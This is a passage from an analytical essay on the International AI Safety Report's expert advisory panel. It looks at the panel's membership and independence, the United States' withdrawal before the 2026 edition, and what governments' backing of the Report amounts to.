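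- **International organisations (2):** the OECD (Audrey Plonk) and the UN (Amandeep Gill).
- **Expert bodies that advise governments (2):** the Netherlands (Haroon Sheikh) and Ukraine (Oleksii Molchanovskyi).
- **Universities and research or innovation centres (10):** Australia (Liming Zhu), Brazil (André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho), Chile (Raquel Pezoa), China (Yi Zeng), Germany (Antonio Krüger), India (Balaraman Ravindran), Indonesia (Hammam Riza), the Republic of Korea (Kyoung Mu Lee), Rwanda (Crystal Rugege) and Spain (Nuria Oliver).
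- **Companies (2):** Japan (Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony Group) and Mexico (José Ramón López Portillo, managing director of LobsterTel).
- **Affiliation unknown (1):** France (Jonathan Collas).

The groups overlap somewhat. McLysaght is both a professor and a government adviser, and Zhu's employer, CSIRO, is a state agency. The members also differ widely in seniority and background. Gill is a UN under-secretary-general, while AlMalek was an associate project manager in July 2025. Four members are chief scientists or science advisers to a government or ministry (Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), but Hatip runs a ministry's department for EU and foreign relations, and Monti is a legal expert.

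In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues count the nominees among "over 100 independent experts", but elsewhere in the same edition they call them "representatives". It is hard for a serving official to be both. An official who comments on a passage about their own country's laws may well have cleared the comment with colleagues first, and a professor picked by a government may want to be picked again. No public source shows whether any member acted on instructions, and the answer probably varies by country. The Report's independence therefore depends more on the writers and the Chair, who can reject members' comments, than on the members themselves.

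Having officials on the panel has advantages too. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed an advisory council meant to balance scientific independence with "political legitimacy". Officials who have read a draft and received answers to their comments can better explain the result to a minister. They may also know about policies and data that the writers have missed.

A member can also pass on other people's views. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe described himself as a conduit between Ireland's AI experts and the Report, and named three academics whose views he had passed on. These experts had pressed for the Report to cover AI's effect on fundamental human rights. He said Ireland objected to earlier drafts on this point, and "the team in the UK" dealt with the objection in later versions.

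This is the clearest public evidence that a panel member's comments changed the text. The member did not identify the passages, and we have only his account, but he had little reason to credit the Secretariat with a change it had not made. The change may explain why the January 2025 edition has no page of differing views.

### How the United States left

The American member of the panel for the January 2025 edition was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The writers finished that edition in early December 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and it was published nine days after Donald Trump took office. Khan's listing is therefore poor evidence of what the new administration thought of the Report.

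The new administration kept the seat at first. In July the UK government listed Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department who worked on AI and technology, as the US nominee. The department had presumably chosen her to replace Khan. Australia and the Philippines had no nominee at the time.

The October and November Key Updates both describe a panel from 30 countries, a count that would include the United States. The United States may therefore have been a member until at least 25 November. But the sentence describing the panel is almost the same in both updates, so the Secretariat could have reused it without checking.

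On 3 February 2026, the United States was missing from the list of nominating countries, and Warren's name was not in the citation. The abstract that Bengio and colleagues posted with the report on 24 February gives the new number, "29 nations", plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. Bengio's website gives the same figure.

When the report came out, Bengio confirmed to a journalist that the United States had declined to support it. He said the country had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not answer the journalist's request for comment, and the United States appears to have made no public statement on the decision.

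The lists support Bengio's account in one respect. When Australia and the Philippines had no nominee, the UK government kept them on the list, marked "awaiting nomination". It could have done the same for the United States if Warren had only changed jobs. The country's removal suggests a decision, most likely made late in 2025 or in January 2026, after there was a draft to comment on.

### Possible reasons

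The US administration may have disliked the content of the 2026 edition, which concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI, where American companies lead. If it had objected to only a few passages, the United States could have recorded its objections in a footnote and stayed on the panel. A footnote would have been little use if the administration objected to the whole project.

The United States' absence may also have been part of a broader retreat from international bodies. The country left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and its positions on the UN's scientific panel and at the New Delhi summit fit the same pattern. Yet less than three weeks after the Report came out, the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, an international text on AI that avoided the words "safety" and "risk". The administration may have objected to the Report's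 subject, or it may have been deciding case by case.

The cause could also have been more mundane, such as a department not getting approval from the rest of the government in time. Bengio's account makes this less likely, because "declined" normally implies a choice. But his is the only first-hand account, and he gave no reason. The wider pattern makes a general reluctance plausible but doesn't rule out an objection to the text.

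### What "over 30" counts

Bengio and colleagues write in several places that the panel's members come from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is true only of the combined total of 29 countries and three organisations. A reader could easily take it to mean more than 30 countries, plus the organisations.

The panel never included more than 30 countries. The phrase was just as accurate before the United States left, when the total was 33, and Bengio's office had already used it in the press releases for the Key Updates. It was therefore probably not invented to hide the departure, but it does hide it, because a reader who compares the publicity from 2025 and 2026 will see the same number. The abstract is clearer, and its wording could easily have been used throughout.

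### What a government's backing amounts to

The 2024 procedures include no document for governments to sign. Journalists and campaigners have nonetheless described countries as backing the Report or refusing to, which goes further than the press release on PR Newswire.

Governments have supported the Report to very different degrees. The United Kingdom, as host and publisher, has done the most. The full editions have forewords by ministers from the United Kingdom (both editions), France (2025) and India (2026). Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the United Kingdom called the first edition a "landmark report", and Kanishka Narayan called the second "an essential tool". Most of the other governments have only supported the idea at Bletchley and nominated someone to the panel. The United States did both, and it is still one of the countries that, in the words of the 2026 abstract, "mandated"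 the series.

Under the disclaimers, a government's support for the report does not imply that it agrees with the text. The wording in January and October 2025 was that the text "does not represent" the views of any of the governments that supported it. From November the wording was "does not necessarily represent", which leaves open whether some of them agree with it.

It is therefore unclear what the United States declined to sign. "Sign" may be the journalist's paraphrase, or Bengio may have used it loosely to mean agreeing to appear in the list of countries. The Secretariat may also have asked each government for permission to print its name, although the published rules don't mention this step. If so, the 29 listed countries agreed to have their names on the Report, which is slightly more than nominating a member but much less than agreeing with the text.

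The United States withdrew its participation and its name from the second edition. It had not endorsed the findings of the first in 2025, and the countries that stayed did not endorse those of the second in 2026. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, on the blog equitablefutures, therefore overstates both points when it claims that the United States backed the first edition and then refused to back "the international scientific consensus" in the second.

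### How much the absence matters

The absence of the United States probably had very little effect on the content of the 2026 report. Panel members can only comment, and Bengio said that the United States had commented on drafts. At least ten of the writers and seven of the Senior Advisers work at American universities or research institutes. The main American developers also reviewed the text, as most of them had in 2025, and OpenAI is listed among the industry reviewers for the first time.

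The argument that the absence of the United States matters is mostly about what happens after publication. As equitablefutures points out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are all American. The US government is better placed than any other to require them to act on the Report's findings. If American officials regard the Report as someone else's project, its findings are less likely to influence the rules these companies must follow. The panel also now has no one whose task is to promote the findings in the United States.

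This loss is real but easy to exaggerate, because American officials can still read the Report, and there is little public evidence of members in other countries promoting it.

The damage to the Report's standing may be greater. The Report is meant to give governments a shared understanding of the science, and Bengio said in the same interview that wider agreement would be better. China's nominee, Yi Zeng, is on all three lists. Because China is on the panel and the United States is not, an American critic can more easily dismiss the Report as foreign, even though many of its writers work in the United States. The American government did comment on this Report in draft, but the writers would lose such comments on future drafts if the absence continued.
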